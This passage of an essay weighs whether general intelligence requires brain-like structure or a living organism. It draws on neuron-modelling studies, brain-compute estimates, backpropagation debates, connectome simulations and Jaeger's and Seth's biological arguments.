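An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total. A biological neuron receives thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, where neighbouring inputs can affect each other before they reach the cell body. The cell then either fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, or stays silent.

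In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) investigated how large an artificial network must be to imitate one biological neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, not recordings from a living cell. They sent random patterns of spikes into the model's synapses (the connections through which neurons receive signals) and recorded when it fired. They then trained networks to predict from the same inputs whether the simulated neuron would fire in each millisecond.

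The researchers began with a simpler textbook neuron, which only adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. Imitating the detailed neuron took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, this network assigned a higher probability of firing to the correct one about 99% of the time. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the journal version, gives a range of five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the researchers' own university, gives a total of 600 to 900 artificial neurons.

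Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. They respond more strongly when the membrane around them is already active, and their effect lasts tens of milliseconds, so the effect of one input depends on what else arrives nearby and when. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicted the spikes just as well. Human neurons seem to be even more complicated. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of every depth tested imitated a model human neuron less accurately than a comparable rat one.

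A neuron doesn't necessarily have the abilities of the deep network needed to predict its behaviour. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network's size as an upper limit, because a smaller one that their training failed to find might do as well. They suggest a direct test, teaching a real neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

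The experiment also poses a problem for the claim that intelligence requires the structure of a brain, because an ordinary deep network imitated the neuron. If intelligence depends on neurons this complicated, developers could in principle replace each one with several hundred artificial neurons. The remaining objections would be that the computer model leaves out something important about real cells, or that the replacement would take too much computing power.

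### How much computation a brain performs

Carlsmith tried to estimate that cost for Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method multiplies the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by how many arithmetic operations it takes to represent the effect:

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1\text{ per second}) \times (1\text{ to }100) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\text{ operations per second}$$

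The firing rate is low because spikes use a lot of energy, although some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second. By one estimate, if every neuron averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The low figure of one operation per spike is based on the assumption that a spike only adds the strength of the synapse to a running total, while 100 operations would allow for more complicated effects.

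The estimate also assumes that simulating a synapse takes no computation while no spike is arriving. A program that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would make $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ updates per second, each taking at least one operation. The estimate further assumes that only the signals a cell sends to other cells matter for performance, so a simulation can leave out most of the chemistry inside the cell.

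Dendrites need not add much computation. Suppose a simple neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a function that takes ten operations, for a total of 1,010 operations. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120, only 11% more. However, if a simulation has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, even when no spikes arrive, dendrites could multiply the total computation by 100 or 1,000.

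The table compares these figures with Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2023. The H100 performs about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations per second, roughly ten times as many as the chip Carlsmith used for comparison in 2020, and newer chips are faster.

| Estimate for a whole brain | Operations per second | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's main range | $10^{13}$ | one hundredth of a chip |
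| Amount he thinks is more likely than not enough | $10^{15}$ | 1 |
| High end of his main range | $10^{17}$ | 100 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | 2 million |

Carlsmith gives a probability below 10% that matching the brain takes more than $10^{21}$ operations per second. He stresses that the numbers are rough and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. Matching the brain also requires memory. If each of $10^{14}$ synapses took one byte, the total would be 100 terabytes, or the built-in memory of about 1,250 H100s.

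On most of these estimates, large AI companies have enough hardware to match one brain many times over. A sceptic can reasonably reply that if they have the computing power and still lack general intelligence, something else must be missing, but it need not be biological. Carlsmith's figures cover running a finished system, not creating one, and he says the right software may be very hard to create. Training also takes far more computation than running. One image-recognition network from the 2010s took a billion times as much computation to train as to classify a single picture.

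### Whether brains use backpropagation

Developers train almost all deep networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each unit contributed to the error. It starts at the output and moves backwards through the layers:

$$\delta_j = f'(a_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k, \qquad \Delta w_{ji} = -\eta\,\delta_j\,x_i$$

Here $\delta_j$ is unit $j$'s share of the error, $w_{kj}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $f'(a_j)$ measures how sensitive unit $j$'s output is to its total input $a_j$. The second formula gives the change in the weight on $x_i$, the signal unit $j$ received from unit $i$. This change depends on the step size $\eta$.

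The sum is the difficult part for a brain. To calculate its share of the error, neuron $j$ would need information about the strength of every synapse through which it affects other neurons, and about the errors of those neurons. Signals cross most synapses in only one direction, so there is no obvious way for this information to get back to neuron $j$. A second set of connections could carry it, but their strengths would have to match those of the first set and change with them. The neurons would also have to keep the error signals separate from the ordinary signals they constantly send.

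In 1989, Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, criticised comparisons between backpropagation and the brain. Gardner revisits that debate in *Where are the cores in this thing?* and notes that researchers have since built powerful networks with designs quite unlike the brain's.

Brains may use something that approximates backpropagation. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward connections can have fixed, random strengths, because the forward connections gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) modeled neurons that keep sensory input separate from feedback from higher layers by receiving them in different parts of the cell, as many cortical neurons do. A network with several layers of these neurons learned to classify images better than a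 single layer could.

Such methods have had less success on hard problems. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several of them on a large collection of photographs, and the methods did much worse than backpropagation. According to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, how the brain might carry out backpropagation is still an open question.

But this question about brains may not matter to engineers, since a computer can read every weight in a network whenever it needs to. The difference supports the claim that general intelligence needs the structure of a brain only if the brain's learning rule can achieve something that backpropagation can't. The best candidate is learning from little data, as children do with language, but nobody has traced that ability to a particular learning rule. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation, suggested in 2023 that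 it may be better than whatever the brain uses, because language models store far more facts than any person does, with far fewer connections.

### Abilities that animals are born with

Zador (2019) concludes in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. He points out that spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and that a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months of birth. In another of his examples, deer mice dig burrows typical of their own species even when raised by a mother of another species that digs different burrows.

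The genome can't achieve this by listing every connection. To specify a connection, it would have to say which of about 100 billion neurons the connection leads to, which takes about 37 bits. For $10^{14}$ synapses, that comes to

$$10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\text{ bits}$$

The human genome holds only about $6 \times 10^{9}$ bits (750 megabytes), so the list would be some 600,000 times too long. (The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a complete list would take up less than a thousandth of its genome.) Our genome must instead contain general rules, such as which types of cell should connect to which of their neighbours. Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it may be useful, because rules short enough to fit in a genome have to capture what is generally helpful rather than accidental details.

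His own explanation of why inborn abilities evolved gives a reason to doubt that intelligence needs them. He imagines two species that become equally capable adults, one almost fully capable at birth and the other only after a month of learning. The first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive and they reproduce sooner. A neural network doesn't have to survive predators while it trains. Animals also can't pass their synapses on to their young, but developers can copy all of a trained network's weights onto as many machines as they like, so every copy starts with everything the original learned.

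Even if the bottleneck is valuable, developers can build it into a deep network. In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues, working with Zador, trained a small network to act as a genome by generating the starting weights of a larger one. The small network compressed those weights by several orders of magnitude, but the larger network could perform nearly as well before any learning as a fully trained one.

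Zador himself makes only the scaling claim. In 2019 he doubted that the artificial networks of the time could match even a mouse just by being made larger, but he proposed using principles from neuroscience to improve them. He also thought that human intelligence might be only a small step beyond a mouse's. Some of his evidence is now outdated, including his remark that networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's abilities in language and reasoning.

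### Seventeen watts

Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, cites an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts while a large computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts, nearly 120,000 times as much. Her 2026 paper turns the difference into an argument about AGI. It goes roughly like this:

1. A process can save energy by exploiting special properties of the material it runs on.
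2. Digital computing gives up these savings, because it is designed to work the same way in any suitable material.
3. Brains evolved with little energy to spare, so they will have used the cheaper, material-dependent processes.
4. Reproducing those processes in another material would therefore be drastically more expensive.
5. So we should not expect human-like AGI without dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new kinds of computing hardware.

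Her main example is chemical signalling. When a spike reaches the end of a neuron, it usually releases molecules whose effects depend on the exact shapes of proteins. An electronic circuit can easily produce a voltage pulse, but it has no efficient equivalent of this chemistry.

Chirimuuta argues about what is feasible rather than what is possible in principle, so her conclusion differs from the strong form of the computability claim. The last step of her argument is the weak one, because the earlier steps concern the resources needed to reproduce what happens inside a brain, and a machine could be generally intelligent without reproducing it. She has in mind a machine that matches the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency. Including energy efficiency in the goal excludes wasteful machines by definition, but none of the usual definitions of AGI mentions energy.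 Even Chollet's definition, which is about efficiency, measures how efficiently a system uses experience, not energy.

The size of the gap also depends on what one compares, since a cluster may serve many people at once. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, which would run a brain for about 51 seconds. Training uses far more energy. Meta's figures for its largest Llama 3 model imply about 22 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, enough to run the brains of more than 7,000 people from birth to the age of 20. Companies have paid for that much energy, and they can then use the trained model millions of times. High costs could delay general intelligence or limit who can use it, but they would make it unfeasible only if no one could pay them.

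The brain's low power consumption also limits how much hidden computation it can be doing. Physics sets a minimum energy for each operation that erases information. According to an estimate Carlsmith discusses, the brain's 20 watts at body temperature would allow at most $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ such operations per second. He doesn't think the argument is conclusive, but it weakens the claim that molecules inside neurons perform vastly more computation than anyone has counted.

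### Aircraft, crows and networks that resemble brains

A standard reply to the brain-structure claim is that aircraft fly without flapping their wings, so evolution's way of doing something need not be the only way. But aircraft do have wings, and the theory of lift explains why engineers can leave out the flapping and the feathers but not the wings. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that identifies which parts of a brain it could do without. The reply therefore has the same weakness as Doctorow's horse analogy, but it has less to prove, because it only has to show that a brain-like structure may be unnecessary, while Doctorow needed to show that machine learning could not succeed.

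The human brain is the only uncontested example of general intelligence. It shows that its structure is sufficient for general intelligence, but not that it is necessary. Animals provide better evidence on whether it is necessary. Crows make tools and solve unfamiliar problems, although their brains lack the six-layered cortex that mammals have. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms. Neither animal has general intelligence by human standards, but they show that quite different arrangements of neurons can produce flexible behaviour.

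Some of the brain's features may not need copying, because networks develop them in training. *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* reports that in networks trained to recognise images, the activity of successive layers parallels that of successive visual areas in the brain. Networks trained to navigate have developed units like grid cells, the neurons that help a rat keep track of where it is. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a study of the fly brain's navigation centre, also notes that some units in trained artificial agents respond in broadly the same way as real neurons.

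These similarities are weaker evidence than they look. The image networks started out as models of the visual system, so their designers had built in part of the resemblance. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported training more than 11,000 networks to keep track of their position. Most of the networks learned to do so, but grid cells appeared only with particular design choices. But if most of the networks could do the task without grid cells, that is further evidence that a machine can have the ability without producing it the way the brain does.

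### Attempts to copy the brain

Some researchers would rather copy the brain than guess which parts matter. Whole-brain emulation would map every neuron and connection and run the result on a computer. Even if physics allows this, the level of detail required is a separate question. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power needed, which Carlsmith reviews, range from $10^{15}$ operations per second for a coarse model to $10^{43}$ for one that tracks individual molecules. Most participants at a workshop on emulation expected the requirement to be between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$.

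Computing power has not been the main obstacle to simulating a brain so far. Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans* in 1986, but Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith in 2020 that no model captured even half of its behaviour. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how each cell responds. Henry Markram, who later launched the European Union's Human Brain Project, said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The project ran from 2013 to 2023 without producing one, and hundreds of neuroscientists publicly protested its direction.

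Fruit flies have given better results. In 2024, a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fly's entire brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used most of this wiring to build a model in which every neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model activated the neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of its other predictions about feeding. The model doesn't learn or account for hunger, but it shows that wiring can explain some behaviour even when the neurons are far simpler than Beniaguev and colleagues' neuron model.

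Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined the two approaches in the same year. They took the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting system and used deep learning to set the unknown connection strengths, training the network to detect movement. Its neurons then behaved much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. So a network can have a brain's wiring and still learn by reducing an error. If general intelligence needs that wiring, the method claim does not follow. The result may not extend to a human brain, which has more than half a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

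Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain in hardware. Fellous and colleagues recommend them because simulating a network on a digital computer wastes energy, while a brain computes directly with the physics of its parts. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, about as many as an owl's brain, and uses up to 2,600 watts. That is more than 10,000 times as much power per neuron as a human brain uses, although Hala Point's neurons can run faster. IBM's NorthPole chip doesn't use spikes, but it places memory next to the processors, somewhat as a brain does, and classified images with about 25 times less energy than a comparable conventional chip. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) list combining spikes with large AI models among the field's open problems. So far, these chips have mainly reduced the energy needed for familiar tasks and have not produced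 new abilities.

The most literal approach uses living cells. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable pulse after a hit and a random one after a miss. Across nearly 400 sessions, cultures given this feedback improved within a few minutes, unlike those without it, though their rallies remained very short. The researchers described the cells as sentient, and about 30 scientists published a reply rejecting that description. In 2026, the company showed about 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom, though much worse than a person would. Such experiments need ordinary software to translate between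 the game and the cells, and if that software also learns, it can be hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the neurons.

These cultures contain real neurons, with all the chemistry that Chirimuuta considers important, but they lack the wiring of a brain. Shiu's fly model reproduces more of what an animal does, using a brain's wiring without any of the chemistry. The comparison is rough, because the fly's wiring evolved over a long time and the cultures had only minutes to learn. Still, it suggests that neurons need the right organisation to do much, and that a simulation can reproduce part of what that organisation does.

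## Whether general intelligence needs a living organism

Some biologists argue that general intelligence requires goals of one's own, and that only something that has to keep itself alive can have them. Shiu's simulated fly responds to sugar but never needs to eat, while a real fly would soon die if it stopped eating. They think this difference matters more than anything about how the neurons are connected.

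*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) sets out this argument in full. Johannes Jaeger, a biologist who also works in philosophy, doubts that anyone will create AGI, but predicts that if it is created, it will come from a biology laboratory. His argument applies to every program on a digital computer, including one that controls a robot, so if it succeeds, it establishes the computability claim as well as the organism claim.

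### How a cell makes itself

A living cell continually makes its own parts. Its metabolism turns nutrients into proteins and fats. The proteins work only after folding into the right shapes, which requires controlled conditions inside the cell. The membrane maintains those conditions by regulating what enters and leaves. The membrane itself consists of fats and proteins that the metabolism produced, and the metabolism can't run without folded proteins. Biologists call this process autopoiesis, or self-production.

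Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, describe this circle more exactly as a closure of constraints. A constraint affects a process without changing while the process runs, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a chemical reaction. Enzymes eventually wear out, so something has to replace them. A system has closure if each of its constraints needs others in the system to produce it and helps to produce others in turn. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, but it lacks closure because it doesn't make its own wick.

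A program doesn't make the computer it runs on, but a cell's genes contain the instructions for the enzymes that read them. A cell therefore has no clean division between software and hardware.

### Where goals come from

Reduced to its steps, Jaeger's argument is:

1. General intelligence includes setting and adjusting one's own goals.
2. Only a system that must act to keep itself in existence has goals of its own.
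3. Only a self-producing system must do that.
4. Programs on digital computers don't produce themselves.
5. So no such program can be generally intelligent.

A bacterium swims towards food and would die without it. Nobody gave it the goal of staying alive, whereas an LLM's goals, such as predicting text or earning reward, came from its developers. An LLM also does nothing to stay in existence, and anyone can store, delete and reload it without affecting how well it works.

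The second step is the hardest to defend. Natural selection determined which chemicals a bacterium swims towards long before that bacterium existed, so the bacterium didn't choose its goals any more than the LLM did. Jaeger can answer that the bacterium's goals serve its own survival, while the LLM's serve somebody else. That is a real difference, but it concerns who benefits from a goal, not how intelligently a system pursues it. To reach a conclusion about ability, Jaeger needs to show that a system without goals of its own will perform worse.

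### Picking out what matters

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) tries to supply that link. If your kitchen catches fire, you notice the exit and ignore the number of tiles on the wall. The situation has an unlimited number of features, and you somehow pick out the few that matter. Jaeger and colleagues call this ability relevance realisation and think all organisms have it.

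Jaeger and colleagues distinguish between small and large worlds, following the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world because its rules settle in advance what can happen and what counts as success. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and most problems have no clear definition. A program might search for the relevant facts, but someone would first have to tell it where to search, which already requires knowing what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms escape this regress by having needs, which make food, for example, relevant to a hungry animal. In their view, nothing is relevant to a system unless things can be good or bad for it.

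Jaeger's own example of a bacterium suggests another possible solution. He says that bacteria have evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins, so a bacterium doesn't have to search through every feature of its surroundings. Training could similarly strengthen a network's response to whatever helps reduce its error. The network would then pick out relevant features without needing anything for itself. Experiments could test whether it does so as well as an animal.

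### The engine block and the coconut

Roli and colleagues have a more specific argument that programs can't improvise. It concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to a particular creature. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

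Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. Its designers meant it to power a car, but people can also use it as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, with bottles in the cylinder bores, or crack coconuts on its corners. They argue that nobody could list all its uses, because new ones appear as people's goals and circumstances change. Nor can you deduce one use from another, since being a good paperweight doesn't imply being good for cracking coconuts. They say that a program can only deduce things from the categories its designers gave it, so it can find a new use only if those categories already imply it. They hold that general intelligence requires improvisation, and conclude that no program an ordinary computer could run can achieve it.

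They then imagine a robot that has to open a coconut, and whose only tool is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it has no way of knowing that this discovery will help, and that discovering it can push the block to the left will not. If the solution takes several steps and none looks like progress until the last, the robot can succeed only by luck.

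### Does a learner need the whole list?

Roli and colleagues are probably right that nobody can list every use of an engine block. But a system can find a use without a list, by proposing one and checking whether it works. They concede that a program could work out how to open a coconut with the block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable objects, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is a use of the block. The program could use the same general knowledge to infer that the block could crack a walnut or smash a window, even if nobody had listed those uses.

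People don't deduce that the block can crack a coconut from its use as a paperweight either. They understand both uses from the block's weight and hardness. So the lack of a deductive connection between uses is no obstacle to a system that reasons from an object's properties. The robot also doesn't have to move at random, because with a good enough world model it could predict the results of many actions before trying any.

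Roli and colleagues could reply that nobody can list all the properties of an object in advance. That's true, but a learner can discover new ones. In an example from *Emergence of Organisms*, a 2020 paper by Roli and Kauffman, a floor-sweeping robot bumps into something and gets a dent. The dent happens to fit some bumps on the floor near the robot's charging sockets, which helps it reach the sockets faster. If the robot's program learned from how long each trip took, it could learn to use the bumps, even though its designers had never thought about dents.

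Roli and colleagues respond to deep learning by arguing that designers still choose which variables a network receives and what counts as improvement. But a network that receives pixels can learn to recognise objects its designers never thought of, just as the cells in your retina don't limit you to seeing things that existed when you were born. Designers choose the measure of improvement, but a broad measure, such as whether the coconut is open, leaves the method to the learner.

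Roli and colleagues also say that a program's outputs depend only on its inputs, not on the history of its internal organisation. A forum post, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, answers that an LLM has gigabytes of such history in its weights, as well as everything in its context. The post is right about trained networks, which can respond differently to the same question after different training.

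None of these replies shows that machines improvise as well as people. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a review from 2022, only proposes a robot that would learn from experience what objects are good for. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave 256 people and three chatbots a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots did better on average, though the best human answers were as good or better. The result is weak evidence of invention because the internet is full of suggestions for reusing household objects. Suggesting a use is also easier than carrying it out.

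The evidence is better on what Roli and colleagues call shifting frames. They describe a riddle that is very hard if you treat it as algebra but easy if you look at the shapes of the digits, because the answer is the number of closed loops, two in an 8 and one in a 6. The ARC puzzles also require the solver to find the right way of looking at a pattern, and the best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the second version. These puzzles are small worlds, but success on them is hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms can't shift perspective at all.

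Roli and colleagues' best empirical support comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers let simulated creatures mutate and compete inside a computer. In a program called Avida, the creatures evolve impressive abilities and some live off others, but the simulations always seem to stop at a certain level of complexity. According to Roli and colleagues, this is because the creatures can only exploit what the programmers defined as food. That may well be the reason, but it shows a limit of the simulated world as much as of the creatures. A robot with a camera in a real kitchen does not have the same problem, because its surroundings aren't limited to what a programmer defined.

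### Robots with needs

If having needs is what matters, engineers could try to give machines some. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin showed in 2014 how to combine reinforcement learning with homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as its temperature within bounds. In the simplest version, the reward for an action is

$$r_t = |h^* - h_t| - |h^* - h_{t+1}|$$

where $h^*$ is the ideal value of the variable, $h_t$ is its value before the action and $h_{t+1}$ is its value afterwards. Suppose a robot's motor works best at 40°C. An action that warms it from 30°C to 35°C earns a reward of 5, while one that warms it from 40°C to 45°C incurs a penalty of 5. So the same amount of warming can be good or bad for the robot, depending on its condition.

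Jaeger and colleagues reject this kind of "machine wanting". They accept that engineers can imitate some aspects of motivation, but say true motivation comes only from being fragile and mortal. Engineers could make a robot fragile too, for example by giving it a motor that overheating would destroy. The robot would then have to act to preserve itself, although it still wouldn't produce its own parts. If Jaeger and colleagues insist on self-production, they need to explain why a robot that replaces a worn-out motor with a bought one should reason any worse than one that grows a new motor.

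A more general reply comes from functionalists, who think that mental abilities depend on how a system's states interact and not on what the system is made of. They can accept Jaeger's own claim that living matter differs from other matter in its organisation, not its composition, and ask why a machine couldn't have the same organisation. Some go further and claim that "life is inherently computational", a view that *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) attributes to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google.

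Jaeger agrees that programs can simulate self-production, as the mathematician John von Neumann showed decades ago with patterns that copy themselves on a grid. But he thinks the simulation will always be incomplete, partly because the biologist Robert Rosen argued mathematically that no single formal model captures everything an organism can do. Roli and colleagues compare this to Gödel's theorem, and also note that number theory remains perfectly usable because the relevant statements it can't prove or disprove are exceedingly rare in practice. If the comparison holds, the behaviour that a model of an organism leaves out might be just as rare, and Roli and colleagues would have to show that general intelligence depends on it.

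### How much depends on the definition

Jaeger accepts that machines outperform people at many tasks, including chess, complicated scheduling and long mathematical proofs. He denies that this amounts to general intelligence, which he defines by seven abilities. Programs can deal with three of them: reasoning, solving problems and, within limits, learning. He thinks they can't use common sense, set their own goals, handle ambiguity or create new ways of representing what they know.

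Most of this second group can be tested. Jaeger writes that there are no double meanings in a purely formal system, but current chatbots can explain a pun or ask which of two meanings you intended. They also answer many questions that seem to require common sense, such as LeCun's about the object on a table. Jaeger can say that chatbots only imitate these abilities, but then he is no longer predicting that they will fail.

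Setting one's own goals is different, because on his account it depends on where the goals come from. Two systems could behave identically, and only the living one would count as setting its own goals. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) goes to the opposite extreme and defines general intelligence as "work on command". By that definition, a machine that did any job you gave it would be generally intelligent even if it never wanted anything. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't require self-chosen goals either, and OpenAI's "highly autonomous" systems would have to work without supervision but wouldn't have to choose the purpose of the work.

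A machine with no purposes of its own might therefore match people at every task it is given. Jaeger's argument has more practical force when nobody sets the task. In a July 2026 interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he still said that organisms differ from AI in their ability to judge which problems are worth solving. The agents that designed useless tests for METR and wrote papers that the original researchers rejected did seem to lack this judgement. But they may have had too little practice, because it's much harder to reward a good choice of problem than a correct answer. Being alive doesn't guarantee this judgement either, since many people choose research problems badly.

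### Searle and Seth on consciousness

John Searle and Anil Seth also defend the importance of biology, but their main arguments are about consciousness, even though readers often cite them as if they agreed with Jaeger about AGI. Searle introduced the term "biological naturalism" for the view that brain processes cause consciousness, which is itself a biological feature of the brain, much as digestion is of the stomach. He thought an artificial system could be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but that running a program would not by itself give it those powers.

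Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding and sets no limit on how well a machine can perform. Searle assumes that the room gives good answers, and argues that good answers don't prove understanding.

Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, uses the term "biological naturalism" a little differently. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that only living systems are conscious, though some may not be. His view doesn't require carbon chemistry, and it allows that an artificial system could be conscious if it were alive in the relevant sense.

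He argues in part that nobody can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, the way one can separate a program from a computer. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by spreading freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so the same spike would both carry a signal and help keep the cell alive.

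Seth's other reasons come from predictive processing, the theory that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. He thinks the brain also predicts the body's internal state and uses these predictions mainly to keep the body alive. He suggests that this is why emotions feel good or bad. He then traces the process down to single cells, which also have to maintain themselves, and concludes that consciousness probably depends on life at every level.

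Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks it probably relies too heavily on predictive processing. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If so, a machine could have them without being alive.

Even if Seth is right about consciousness, very little follows about intelligence. Like Quattrociocchi and colleagues, he defines intelligence by the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may itself be intelligent. He leaves open the possibility that some forms of intelligence depend on biological processes that no computer can simulate well enough. He also notes that current AI does badly at some things that seem closely connected with consciousness in people,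 such as learning from little data and knowing when one might be wrong. But he thinks it reasonable that engineers could build useful versions of these abilities in ways unlikely to produce consciousness, which implies that a system could have them without being conscious.

### Storms and sums

Some simulations produce the thing they simulate, and others don't. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and critics of AI conclude from this that a simulated mind wouldn't really think. But a computer that simulates an accountant adding up a bill produces an actual total.

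According to Seth, a simulation is guaranteed to be the real thing only if computation is enough to produce that thing. A storm requires water and wind, which no computation provides, whereas a sum requires only the right relation between the input numbers and the result.

| What the computer simulates | What the real thing requires | Is the simulation the real thing? |
|---|---|---|
| A rainstorm | Falling water | No |
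| Digestion | The chemical breakdown of food | No |
| Adding up a bill | The correct total | Yes |
| A game of chess | Legal moves by each side in turn | Yes |
| Diagnosing a disease from test results | A diagnosis supported by the results | Yes, if it is accurate enough |
| Feeling pain | Disputed | Only if computation is enough for experience |

Someone might object that a simulated person in the simulated storm would feel wet. Seth replies that this assumes a simulated person can feel anything, which is the point in dispute.

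By most definitions, intelligence is like the sum and the diagnosis, because it consists in what a system can do or learn to do. If a machine only "simulated" the discovery of a new drug, we would still have the drug. On Jaeger's definition, part of intelligence is more like the storm, because he thinks a simulated organism has nothing at stake and so has no goals of its own, however well it acts as if it did. The storm argument therefore can't settle whether a program could be generally intelligent, because people who define intelligence differently will also disagree about which row of the table it resembles.

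### What could count against the organism claim

If a machine that was clearly not alive could do about everything that people can, including spotting unfamiliar opportunities and choosing worthwhile projects, then general intelligence, in the ordinary sense of the term, would not require a living organism.

Jaeger's predictions about performance make this version of the claim testable. He says that algorithms "cannot compete with us" where people have to choose goals, use common sense or deal with misleading information. Researchers could put machines and people in an unfamiliar workshop with broken equipment and a vague request for help. Judges would score the results without knowing which came from machines. The researchers would need to use objects too new to appear in the training data and agree on the scoring beforehand. If machines matched people across many such tests, Jaeger's predictions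 would be false.

It's less clear that Jaeger and his colleagues would give up their conclusion. Roli and colleagues consider the possibility that nobody could distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency by observation. They call this a serious objection and admit that it might make their argument practically unimportant. But they stand by their account because it also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, and because they think it explains agency better than an algorithmic account does. Those may be good reasons to use their concept of agency in biology, but they don't show that a machine without such agency would be less capable.

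A program's success at improvising might not persuade them either. They could say that the solution was already implicit in the program's data and design, as they do when a chess program surprises its opponent. Unless they say beforehand which solutions would not be implicit, no success could count as evidence against their view.

Seth is more open to being wrong, and says that his case isn't watertight and may be mistaken altogether. But he also says that we have no reliable test for consciousness outside humans and perhaps some other animals. A machine's achievements could therefore disprove a claim that some ability requires life, but they wouldn't disprove Seth's claim that only living things can feel.
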